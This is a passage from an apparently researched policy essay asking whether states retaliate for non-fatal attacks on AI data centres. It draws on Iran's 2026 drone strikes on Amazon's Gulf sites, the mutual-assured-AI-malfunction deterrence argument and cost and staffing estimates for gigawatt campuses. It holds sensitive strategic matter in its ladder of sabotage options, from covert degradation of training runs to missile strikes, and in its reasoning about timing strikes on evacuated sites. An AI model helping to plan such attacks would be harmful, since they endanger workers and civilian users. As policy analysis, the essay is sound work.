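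The contrast fits the weak version of the threshold, but the two attacks differed in more than deaths. Governments treat consulates as specially protected, everyone could see that an air strike had hit the building, and by 2024 the war in Gaza was under way. Iran had also lost people before without launching missiles at Israel. In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons research, and Iran blamed Israel. Parliament responded within days by ordering enrichment to 20 per cent, which the government began in January. Iran thus responded in much the same way to a killing and an explosion less than five months apart. In April 2021 an Iranian official said that neither assassinations nor damage to facilities would stop the country's progress, according to the International Crisis Group.

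Secrecy probably did more than the lack of deaths to prevent retaliation for Stuxnet and al-Kibar. Iran did not know at first that it had been attacked, while Syria knew but kept quiet because it had something to hide. Secrecy protected the attacker less in 2021, when Iran accused Israel within a day, but the lack of an official Israeli claim still made it easier for Iran to choose when and how to respond.

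Military weakness is the explanation for restraint that fits the most cases. Iraq, Syria and Iran all faced a stronger opponent that had nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and each could expect to lose more than it gained from an exchange of air strikes. Fighting another war weakened Iraq's position further in 1981, but Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2021 held back without fighting a major war of their own. None of these states could bomb its attacker with a good chance of gaining more than it lost, so the cases can't show whether a state that could do so would hold back after losing an empty building.

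## What followed the strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026?

In early March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain belonging to the American company Amazon. Unlike Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, the United States was much stronger than the attacker and could bomb it. But the United States was already bombing Iran when the drones struck, so it is hard to tell whether the damage provoked a separate response.

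The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a "hyperscale" cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Hyperscale providers are the few companies that rent out computing power on a very large scale.

### Three sites in under a day

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, divides each of its regions into at least three zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and cooling. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, but far enough apart that a single accident should not disable two of them. The UAE and Bahrain are separate regions.

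AWS's public incident log gives the clearest timeline. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on Sunday 1 March, "objects" struck a data centre in the UAE and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators. Just before 10 the next morning, AWS reported failures in a second UAE zone and in one Bahraini zone, within about three minutes of each other. The Stack pointed out that AWS did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after its first notice. AWS then confirmed that drones had directly struck two sites in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

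Some published accounts give different times. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, places the UAE strikes before sunrise on 1 March, while Tom's Hardware dates all three strikes to that Sunday. The AWS log uses Pacific time, so 4:30 a.m. in the log was 4:30 p.m. in the UAE. The second round of failures began late on Sunday evening Pacific time, which was Monday morning in the Gulf. Confusion over time zones would explain both discrepancies. For the Monday failures, though, the log shows only when services failed, so the drones may have struck somewhat earlier.

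The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and power supply, and water from fighting the fires did further damage. AWS's storage service can survive the loss of one zone, and it kept working normally after the first strike. Once two UAE zones were down, customers often failed to store or retrieve data, and they could not start new virtual machines anywhere in the region. The outage also affected Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. The ride-hailing company Careem, several payment firms and some of the largest Emirati banks reported disruption.

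AWS's estimate of the recovery time grew from hours on 1 March to at least a day on 2 March and several months on 30 April. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone it had lost. AWS said most customers had by then moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported that more than 130 computing services were still down in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain in September, and that AWS had restored only five in each place. AWS had added nothing to its public log by 13 November.

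### Was anyone hurt?

No published account appears to establish whether the strikes killed or injured anyone at the sites. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that Amazon did not say whether any employees were hurt. Amazon's statements refer only to the safety of its staff during the recovery. The strikes were probably non-fatal, since a death at an Amazon site would probably have become news within eight months, but this is an inference from the absence of reports.

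There is also no sign that Iran chose its timing to spare people, as Israel did at Osirak and American planners did in June 2019. The second round of failures at the Amazon sites came at nine or ten on a Monday morning, when staff would normally be at work. Amazon may have sent people home after the first strike, but Iran could not have counted on that.

### Did Iran aim at the data centres?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, saying they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). According to Tom's Hardware, the Guards also said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

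The drones hit the two UAE sites directly but only landed near the one in Bahrain. The Guards may have aimed at the Bahrain site and missed, or they may have been attacking something else nearby and claimed the data centre afterwards because damaging an American technology company looked like a success. RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, which would fit either explanation.

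The UAE strikes are easier to judge. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit those sites deliberately, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones could easily hit such a large building. The timing supports this view, because two direct hits on separate zones of the same company, less than a day apart, are hard to attribute to chance. A single stray hit on a data centre would not be surprising, since Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war.

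According to RUSI, whether Iran's leaders or a junior commander ordered the strikes makes little difference to Iran's strategic reasons for them. The distinction could matter more to a government deciding how to respond. In June 2019, Trump was more willing to excuse the loss of an American drone while he believed that a local officer had acted on his own.

Iran's military reason for the strikes was probably weak, even if it was sincere. RUSI doubts that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel was using these buildings. Sean Gorman, an American Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that the government keeps its more sensitive cloud work in facilities inside the United States, though he accepted that the strikes might have affected some contractor data. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, show American allies that supporting the war would have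 consequences, and disrupt ordinary life. None of these aims required destroying military data.

The claim of military use also served as a legal defence. Iran's Mehr News agency argues in a Persian-language analysis, *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims no longer has the immunity of a civilian site. RUSI accepts that such a site can be a lawful target, but counts lost data and disruption to essential services as harm to civilians. It doubts that hosting some American or Israeli military work would necessarily justify that harm. An attacker would also struggle to find out what a commercial data centre was hosting, because cloud companies do not publish client lists and can move work between buildings.

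### Threats to companies and campuses

After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. In late March, the Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies as potential targets. One was G42, an Emirati company, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), so the threats extended beyond American firms.

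Elastic's customer notice, *Connectivity disruption for AWS Bahrain (me-south-1)* (2026), recorded a further disruption to Amazon's Bahrain region that was continuing on 24 March. On 1 April, a day after the Guards threatened Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta and others, a source told the Financial Times that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, noted that Bahrain's interior ministry had reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. The ministry did not name the company or mention casualties.

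Amazon did not immediately comment on the April report. In September it confirmed that the whole Bahrain region had become unavailable after a disruption to a second zone in April, and that several zones were damaged. It did not mention a drone or missile as part of that disruption, but the timing makes the reported strike the likely cause. If so, the April strike is better evidence than the near miss in March that Iran was aiming at data centres in Bahrain.

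Iran also threatened sites built for AI. The UAE is building a campus near Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, with the American AI company OpenAI as its planned first tenant. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reported that Iran had named the campus as a target. Mehr News noted that it was near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American forces. There is no report that Iran has struck the campus.

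The threats continued in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, warned that American data centres and cables in the region could be destroyed if fighting resumed. He added that Iran had not yet selected specific targets, according to Báo Mới's *Hạ tầng số hơn 2.000 tỷ USD của Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report. Later that month, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". He said it would punish governments and firms in the region that gave money, land or energy to AI companies aiding attacks on Iran.

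Iranian officials apparently think threatening data centres is useful. The earlier strikes make the threats more believable, but a threat is easy to make and does not prove that Iran expects to escape retaliation.

### Who responded, and how?

The attacks on the data centres affected a company and at least three governments, and their losses differed.

| Party | What it lost | Reported response |
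|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Buildings, equipment and income | Moved customers elsewhere, suspended charges and began replacing equipment in the UAE |
| UAE | Cloud services on its territory, including some used by banks | Let some organisations move data abroad; began revising its AI campus |
| Bahrain | Its entire AWS region | Fought the April fire and blamed Iran for it |
| United States | An American company's property, and perhaps some contractor data | None specifically about the data centres |

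Reports on the strikes describe no American, Emirati or Bahraini military action against Iran specifically over the data centres. This is weak evidence that there was none, because most of them cover outages and investment. The UAE's foreign ministry and the Abu Dhabi government's media office did not answer the Wall Street Journal's questions in September.

Even a thorough search of official statements might not settle the matter, because Iran also attacked airports, hotels, oil and gas facilities and American bases in the Gulf. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) listed an Emirati aluminium producer and Qatar's state energy company among the firms with longer-term damage. A government could therefore condemn Iran's attacks as a whole, or bomb a drone base in response to them, without mentioning data centres.

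The drone that Iran shot down at the end of May is a more useful comparison, because a ceasefire was in force and Washington had to explain why it was bombing Iran again. The reported strikes on Amazon's sites all came earlier, when Washington did not need a new reason for each raid.

The UAE's clearest response was to look for ways to make its facilities harder to destroy. It is considering a network of smaller, protected sites across the country instead of one campus of ten square miles. Officials have also discussed underground buildings and drone defences, but EnterpriseAM reported in October that the plan was not final. These measures are protection rather than retaliation, because dispersed data centres do not threaten the attacker as Iraq's dispersed weapons programme did after Osirak.

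Amazon mainly responded by advising customers to leave the region, although it also promised to return. It was replacing equipment in the UAE and planned to announce more about Bahrain in early 2027. It still intended to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026.

If Iran wanted to frighten investors, it only partly succeeded. The internet analyst Doug Madory compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, telling the Wall Street Journal that "if you hit two, you scare the others off". Insurance costs rose sharply, and OpenAI had not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus by September. But analysts cited by EnterpriseAM said work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued.

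The record of attacks on Iran's own digital infrastructure is also incomplete. RUSI says the United States and Israel attacked it physically and with cyber operations, but does not name a data centre or give dates. If those attacks came before 1 March, Iran's strikes on Amazon may have been a response in kind. If they came later, they could be the closest thing to an in-kind response to the Amazon strikes, though they could just as easily have been part of the existing campaign.

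### An American building on Emirati soil

Iraq owned the reactor it lost at Osirak and governed the land beneath it. The Gulf data centres belonged to an American company but were in the UAE and Bahrain, so it is unclear which government an attacker should expect to respond.

Under the law of self-defence, the host state has the more obvious claim, because the drones struck its territory. The United States could help defend it, but in *Nicaragua v. United States* the International Court of Justice held that a state must declare itself the victim of an armed attack and ask for help before others may use force on its behalf. American ownership of the data centres alone might not give the United States its own right of self-defence. In *Oil Platforms*, the court held that an attack on a tanker that did not fly the American flag was not in itself an attack on the United States, whoever owned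 the ship.

Political leaders may set a different threshold for retaliation. The United States justified its strikes on Iran in July 2026 by citing attacks on commercial ships and their crews, so it was willing to use force over harm to commerce abroad. The AI campus near Abu Dhabi also has closer links to the American government than an ordinary office abroad. The United States agreed to let the UAE buy advanced AI chips, and Trump was present when Emirati leaders unveiled the project in May 2025, so an attack on it could embarrass him personally.

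Retaliation could be less likely when a data centre's owner is from a different country than its host, because each government could leave it to the other. The UAE is close to Iran and very exposed to further attacks, while American leaders could regard the damage as a commercial loss on someone else's territory. But an attacker has to predict the reactions of two governments, and either might retaliate.

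The arrangement also makes it unclear whose deaths would count toward a casualty threshold. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners, so a strike could kill everyone on shift at an American-owned data centre without killing an American or an Emirati. Pompeo's private warning in 2019 was about American service members, and it is hard to know whether Washington would treat the death of an Indian engineer employed by Amazon the same way. The presence of a single visiting American technician could make a strike much more dangerous for the attacker. An attacker is unlikely to know the nationalities of the people inside, which may matter as much as their number.

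### What the war makes it impossible to test

The American and Israeli assault had killed many people, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials, before the first drone hit an Amazon site. Iran struck the data centres as part of its retaliation. The strikes show that a government may respond to deaths on its side by destroying expensive property, including that of a company that took no direct part in the attack.

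They show much less about how the United States or a Gulf state would respond to losing a data centre in peacetime, when retaliating would mean starting a conflict rather than adding targets in an existing one.

The damaged buildings were also general cloud facilities, not sites for training the most advanced AI models. They stored data and ran software for many customers, most of whom could move to another region if they had backups. The owner of a large training cluster might not find another site with enough suitable chips, and could lose far more equipment. The Wall Street Journal put the cost of AI data centres at $50 billion or more per gigawatt of capacity.

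## Would a strike on an AI facility stay below the threshold?

No peacetime attack on a site that trains or runs the most advanced AI models is publicly known. Such an attack would test the casualty threshold more clearly than the Gulf strikes did. Some strategists expect governments to threaten such attacks, and a few think the threat would make the world safer.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

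*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would sit by while a rival built superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Since either outcome would threaten other states' survival, they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expected this, none would dare to race for a monopoly. The paper calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

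They describe a ladder of possible attacks, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading an AI developer's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly degrading a training run, so that the finished model disappoints |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupting a data centre or its power supply by hacking |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or a power plant that supplies it |
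| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening things unrelated to AI |

The steps differ in how visible the attack is, whether it uses physical force and how far it spreads, but not in whether anyone dies. A strike that destroys an empty data centre is on the same step as one that kills everyone inside, though a casualty threshold would place them far apart.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary", because spying and hacking should be enough to disable a dangerous project. They want states to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects so that nobody has to resort to missiles. But their argument still relies partly on missiles. One reason they think a state couldn't protect a bid for superintelligence is that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to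 five times as long.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM involves preemption rather than retaliation. A state would disrupt a rival's project because it saw a threat coming, which they regard as potentially proportionate self-defence. The government that lost the data centre would probably see it instead as a foreign attack on its property, perhaps on its own soil, and would have to decide how to respond. MAIM can slow AI development peacefully only if that response is mild, so its supporters need a reason to expect restraint. The absence of deaths is an obvious candidate.

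### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has tried to put numbers on the argument. In his main scenario the United States leads in AI and China considers attacking. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the case for MAIM into three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
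2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

Delaney gives several reasons why the United States might back down. He thinks the American public cares little about unrivalled power and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. The United States could also achieve most of its aims if both countries remained great powers, so it would have much to gain from a deal. China might offer one, because a government frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably agree to limit its own AI too.

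But the attacks might not stop the work, which could continue underground or across many sites. The United States might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. American hawks could portray a deal as weakness. And if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, Delaney expects the United States to escalate.

Delaney's 60 per cent is a personal judgment about whether the United States would back down, which here means giving up the race. It isn't the chance that the United States would refrain from bombing China, because a president could order a limited strike in reply and then negotiate, or order no strike and keep building. The figure also covers every kind of attack that causes a six-month delay, including hacking, so the chance of American restraint after a missile strike could be quite different.

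None of Delaney's reasons for or against backing down is about how many Americans had died. Elsewhere he suggests that a strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people and carry less risk of escalation, which assumes that deaths matter. But his list of attacks China might make, in ascending order of severity, puts frequent assassinations of leading researchers below conventional missile strikes on data centres and the electricity grid. If he had ranked the attacks by deaths, assassinations would come above a missile strike on an empty building. He apparently regards an open military attack on American territory as graver than a series of killings.

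### How a campus differs from a drone

The best-documented case of American restraint after a non-fatal attack is the response to Iran's shootdown of a Global Hawk drone in June 2019. A large AI campus in the United States differs from that drone in nearly every way that might affect a president's decision.

| | Global Hawk, 2019 | Large AI campus in the United States | Does this favour restraint over the campus? |
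|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Near or inside Iranian airspace | American soil | No |
| People on site | None | Dozens or hundreds, and thousands during construction | Only if they have left |
| Cost | $130 million | Tens of billions of dollars | No |
| Time to replace | Short, since the US had others | One to two years or more | No |
| Civilian users | None | Potentially millions | Mostly no |
| National power | One surveillance aircraft | Perhaps central to the country's lead in AI | No |
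| Hiding the attack | Impossible after Iran claimed it | Hard for a missile, easier for sabotage | Only for sabotage |

Location is probably the clearest difference between the Global Hawk shootdown and a strike on an AI facility. Iran could claim that the drone had strayed over its border, but an attacker could not make that claim about a data centre in Texas.

A government can have a lot at stake in an AI facility. The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, helps to build and run ChatGPT, and Trump was the first to announce it officially, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (2026) reports that executives promoted the wider project as a way to give the United States a comfortable lead over China. A president who had presented a campus as proof of national strength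 would find it awkward to call its destruction a commercial loss. There are also houses across the street from the site, so an attack could kill people even if the staff had been evacuated.

Disruption to civilian users is a less certain reason for force. An outage that millions of people notice would create pressure to respond, and the government couldn't keep the attack quiet. But public anger might fade quickly if the company moved its customers to other sites within days, the way many Amazon customers moved after the Gulf strikes.

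A destroyed campus would take much longer to replace than a drone, because the military already has other drones. At Abilene, builders began clearing land in May 2024. The first building began operating about 16 months later, and the last two probably did in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres. A government in a hurry might rebuild faster. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its first large cluster in 122 days, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes.

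Even a two-year rebuild might not restore the owner's position, because the largest sites keep growing. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace continued, a record-holding campus destroyed by a missile and rebuilt to the same design two years later would have about a tenth of the capacity of the new record holder.

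These differences make a campus look much more dangerous to attack than a drone, but the attacker's strength also matters. The states most likely to threaten American AI projects have nuclear weapons. As in the Black Sea in 2023, the danger of a wider war would be a serious reason for restraint. The United States would have to weigh it against the danger that an unanswered strike would leave every other American campus exposed to the next one.

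### A one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a missile destroys an American campus whose computers draw one gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Abilene campus, whose computers draw 824 megawatts, at $31.2 billion. At the same rate, a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $38 billion, or the price of roughly 290 Global Hawks.

The $38 billion is an estimate, and Epoch AI seems to apply the same cost per megawatt to another large campus planned in Texas. In an earlier overview, Epoch AI gave a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computer hardware. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports estimates of $35 billion from the investment firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Across this range, the cost equals that of about 270 to 460 Global Hawks. One of Abilene's eight buildings, at $3.9 billion, cost the same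 as 30 Global Hawks.

Estimates of how many people are on such a site vary much more. *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that large data centres often employ dozens to a few hundred people once running. For Abilene, Texas Standard gives about 300 permanent jobs, while representatives of Oracle, which owns the chips there, told Texas Public Radio to expect 1,000. An Oracle fact sheet (2025) put the figure at nearly 1,700, but that included a nearby expansion that OpenAI has since dropped.

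Fewer people would be inside during a strike than the number of jobs suggests. Staffing one post around the clock takes about four full-time workers, because a week has 168 hours. If every job at the campus were part of such a rotation, 300 jobs would mean about 70 people on site at any moment, and 1,000 jobs would mean about 240. The real figure would be higher by day and lower at night, but a working campus would rarely be empty unless people had been warned to leave.

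A campus under construction holds far more people than a finished one. Epoch AI reports about 3,000 workers at Abilene in July 2025, and two months later Oracle counted more than 6,400 construction workers on site every day. OpenAI was already using the first building by then, and for more than a year the campus ran AI in its finished buildings while workers completed the rest. WTOP News reports that Microsoft has since planned two more buildings next door. A state that wanted to stop an AI project before completion would therefore have to strike while the site was most crowded.

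#### What six months would mean

Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. For comparison, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January. If the leading private developer made no progress for six months while open developers kept their pace, open models would overtake it after about four months and finish two months ahead.

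How far open-weight models lag behind the leader depends on the skill. By October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in hacking, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A leader that made no progress for six months would therefore keep at most a small lead in hacking. A government might care more about that lead than about one in general ability, since hacking has direct military uses.

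Destroying one campus probably wouldn't delay the country by six months. OpenAI has more than half a dozen other sites under development in the United States, and its American competitors have their own. The company that lost the campus could fall behind while the country kept its lead. If so, the attack would cause enormous financial damage without achieving the goal of a state following the logic of MAIM.

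#### Three rules for deciding

How the United States would respond depends on which losses its leaders count, and three simple rules give different answers.

Under a rule that counts only deaths, the value of the campus would not affect the response. The United States would strike back if the missile killed a night shift of 70, but would limit itself to measures short of force, such as sanctions or a cyber operation, if everyone had left before the attack.

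A second rule would also count damage that people consider as bad as deaths. At an illustrative rate of $400 million per death, drawn from Leal and Musgrave's survey, the loss of a $38 billion campus would count as about 95 deaths. The exact number means little, but under any rule of this kind, the loss of an empty campus would count as very serious.

Leaders might instead consider what the campus was used for. If it mostly served chatbot users and other sites could take over, losing it would not weaken the country much. If it was training the model that the country's lead over China depended on, the strike could amount to a strategic attack even though nobody had died.

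| What the attack does | Deaths only | Deaths or equivalent damage | Strategic function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys an evacuated campus that serves ordinary customers | No force | Force | No force |
| Destroys an evacuated campus that is training the country's leading model | No force | Force | Force |
| Kills ten workers in a building that the country can easily spare | Force | Force | No force |
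| Damages little equipment, but ruins the leading model's training run | No force | Perhaps no force | Force |

The table simplifies each rule by ignoring the danger of a wider war, and its rows are not equally likely to occur. A state following the logic of MAIM would have little reason to destroy a campus that only served customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections and other transparency measures partly so that states can leave such sites alone. The obvious target would be a project that the attacker believed was about to give its rival a decisive advantage. The victim would also have the strongest strategic reason to respond to the loss of such a project, and in that case only the deaths rule predicts restraint.

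The deaths rule has failed in some past cases, and nobody appears to have published a wargame or survey on how leaders, officers or the public would respond to an attack on an AI facility. A useful experiment would separately vary the number of deaths, the cost of the damage and the work the facility was doing, and would tell participants that the attacker had nuclear weapons.

### Missiles in flight

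All three rules assume that the president knows what the attack has done. If China launched a long-range missile, the president might decide how to respond before anyone could know. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to hit the United States with long-range missiles that Washington would know were non-nuclear. American warning systems would detect the launch, and officials would have to consider that the warhead might be nuclear.

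In that case, the attacker's choice of an empty building would not make the United States more restrained while the missile was in the air. China could announce that the warhead was conventional, but the United States might not believe an enemy that had just fired at it. Delaney thinks this risk might make China especially reluctant to use such missiles. The risk also makes Iran's attack on a drone in June 2019 a poor guide to a missile strike on Texas, because Washington had no reason to think the drone attack might be the start of a nuclear war.

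The danger would be smaller if the attacker used weapons that clearly could not carry nuclear warheads, or struck a campus in a third country, as Iran did in the Gulf. But an attack from close by would leave the United States asking how an enemy had got so near and what else it meant to hit.

### Sabotage that nobody sees

Covert and cyber sabotage are much more likely than missile strikes to avoid a forceful reply. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers struggle to predict the outcome of a training run even when nothing is wrong, so an intruder could make sabotage look like ordinary failure. They expect some such attacks to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout".

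Stuxnet gives some support to the view that covert sabotage of an AI facility could avoid retaliation, since Iran could not retaliate while it still blamed faulty equipment. While sabotage stays hidden, the attacker doesn't depend on a casualty threshold to prevent a response.

The harm could still be very large. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs its owner about $8.5 billion a year, mostly for chips and buildings that must be paid for even when idle. Hackers who kept the campus idle for six months without breaking anything would waste roughly $4 billion, the cost of 30 Global Hawks. Applied consistently, the second rule would equate this loss with about ten deaths. In practice, an idle building produces no wreckage or deaths, and a company might prefer to tell its investors that it had suffered technical delays.

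MAIM would make this secrecy harder to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage dangerous projects to be common knowledge, because a threat cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. A government that knew its rival was ready to sabotage its AI would suspect the rival whenever an important training run failed. It might find real sabotage sooner, but it might also blame the rival for an ordinary fault.

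Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can deter a project whoever the saboteur is. This is a reasonable point about deterrence, but it leaves open whether the victim would retaliate. If governments behave like Sukin and Hedgecock's cadets, who escalated more often but less intensely after deniable attacks, a hidden campaign might lead to a long exchange of sabotage rather than air strikes or peace.

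An overt cyberattack carries more risk because the victim knows that something has happened. Past American restraint after cyberattacks is a weak guide, since most of those attacks destroyed little. Hendrycks and Khoja note that US generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They use this to argue that deterrence can work without precise limits, but it also means that an attacker who shut down a large AI campus by hacking could not be sure that causing no deaths would keep the attack below an American threshold.

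Covert attacks can also cause casualties. Delaney's list of covert sabotage includes blowing up a data centre as well as hacking one. The 2021 explosion at Natanz endangered a whole night shift. If covert sabotage killed American workers, secrecy might delay a response only until investigators identified the attacker.

### If the struck state is China

Delaney says his argument could also apply with the roles reversed, if the United States attacked a Chinese project. The three rules would then give somewhat different results.

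Chinese sites seem to be smaller than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. Destroying it would probably cost China much less money than losing a one-gigawatt campus would cost the United States. But China has less computing power to begin with, so a smaller site could matter more to its AI programme. China's response would therefore be milder if it depended on the damage, but might not be if it depended on the site's strategic function.

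China's response would also depend on whether its leaders think AI is as important as their attacker does. Delaney observes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that current language models will lead to superintelligence. If Xi Jinping shared that doubt, he might regard the destruction of a data centre as a costly industrial loss and see little reason to risk a war over it. But he might also find it hard to believe that the United States had bombed the Chinese mainland just to slow down a technology he considered overrated, and could reasonably suspect that the strike was the start of a larger attack.

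Delaney's reasons for expecting the United States to back down don't all apply to China. One is that a democratic public would rather avoid nuclear war than achieve supremacy. China's leaders answer to their public differently, and they may fear looking weak to their colleagues as much as they fear war. They could also expect an American government with superintelligence to try to remove them from power, which would make giving up their own project more dangerous. But China is already behind in computing power, so it might welcome a deal that slowed both countries.

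The Communist Party could probably keep covert sabotage out of the Chinese news. A missile strike would be harder to hide, at least from foreigners, because analysts already use satellite images to follow construction at large data centres. Beijing might be able to play down the strike at home for a few days, but it would know that other governments had seen the damage and were waiting for its response.

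## Does keeping people away from AI facilities prevent war or invite attack?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build large AI data centres far from cities. They call this "city avoidance" and compare it with the Cold War practice of putting missile silos and command posts away from major population centres. A rival's attack on a remote data centre would not endanger a city. Delaney adds that a state could sabotage such a site with less loss of life and less risk of escalation, especially if the site were also away from important military and civilian infrastructure.

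Building AI facilities in remote areas would protect neighbours more than staff. A remote campus still needs technicians and guards, and a one-gigawatt site might have 70 to 240 people inside at any moment. Remote siting would make a non-fatal attack easier, but an attacker would still have to give a warning to avoid killing the people inside.

The main objection is that if states rarely retaliate for non-fatal attacks, a site that a rival can destroy without killing anyone is a more attractive target. An attacker that feared air strikes in return for 100 deaths might be willing to destroy an empty building if it expected only sanctions. The comparison with missile silos is misleading here because attacking a silo, even one in the countryside, would probably have started a nuclear war.

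Supporters of MAIM, though, oppose fortifying data centres, partly because they want any state that races for superintelligence to expect sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

Delaney recommends remote siting to people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence. He also advises them against the highest standard of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch and hack AI projects rather than bomb them. He advises people who prefer the race to harden data centres, prepare to spread training across many sites, and commit the United States to severe retaliation.

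### More attacks, fewer reprisals

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg accepts that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more inclined to shoot down a rival's drones, and writes that he demonstrated this in a second wargame. In *Game of Drones*, he explains that attacking a drone lets a state object to a rival's conduct, show strength to its own public and learn about the rival's military capabilities, with less danger than attacking a crewed aircraft.

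European governments also seem more willing to shoot down drones than piloted aircraft. According to MIT News, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the Russian drones that entered their territory in 2025. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

In its survey, CNAS asked people whether they would send an aircraft into a contested area, shoot down an enemy's aircraft there, and retaliate if the enemy shot down theirs. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, published a summary of the results.

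| Decision | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Would send it into a contested area | Almost 70% | 38% |
| Would shoot down an enemy's | 71% | 58% |
| Would retaliate with force for losing one | 23% | 67% |

(The 67 per cent is slightly above the 64 per cent among Americans recruited online, probably because AFCEA was describing a different group of respondents.)

If governments behaved like these respondents, and each decision were independent, about 16 per cent of drones sent into a contested area would be attacked in a way that led to forceful retaliation (0.71 × 0.23). For crewed aircraft the figure would be about 39 per cent. But people are also much more willing to send drones. Including the decision to send the aircraft lowers the figures to about 11 per cent for drones and 15 per cent for crewed aircraft, so most of the drone's advantage disappears.

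This crude calculation shows how removing people can make each confrontation safer but do little to reduce the overall danger. According to MIT News, Lin-Greenberg warns of a moral hazard in which leaders start more confrontations because they think losing a drone matters little.

Nobody sends a data centre into contested airspace, so the first row of the table doesn't apply to one. What matters is whether retaliation falls by more than attacks rise. Let A be the chance that a rival attacks and R the chance that the victim replies with force if it does. Emptying a site lowers the risk of war only if

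A(empty) × R(empty) < A(staffed) × R(staffed).

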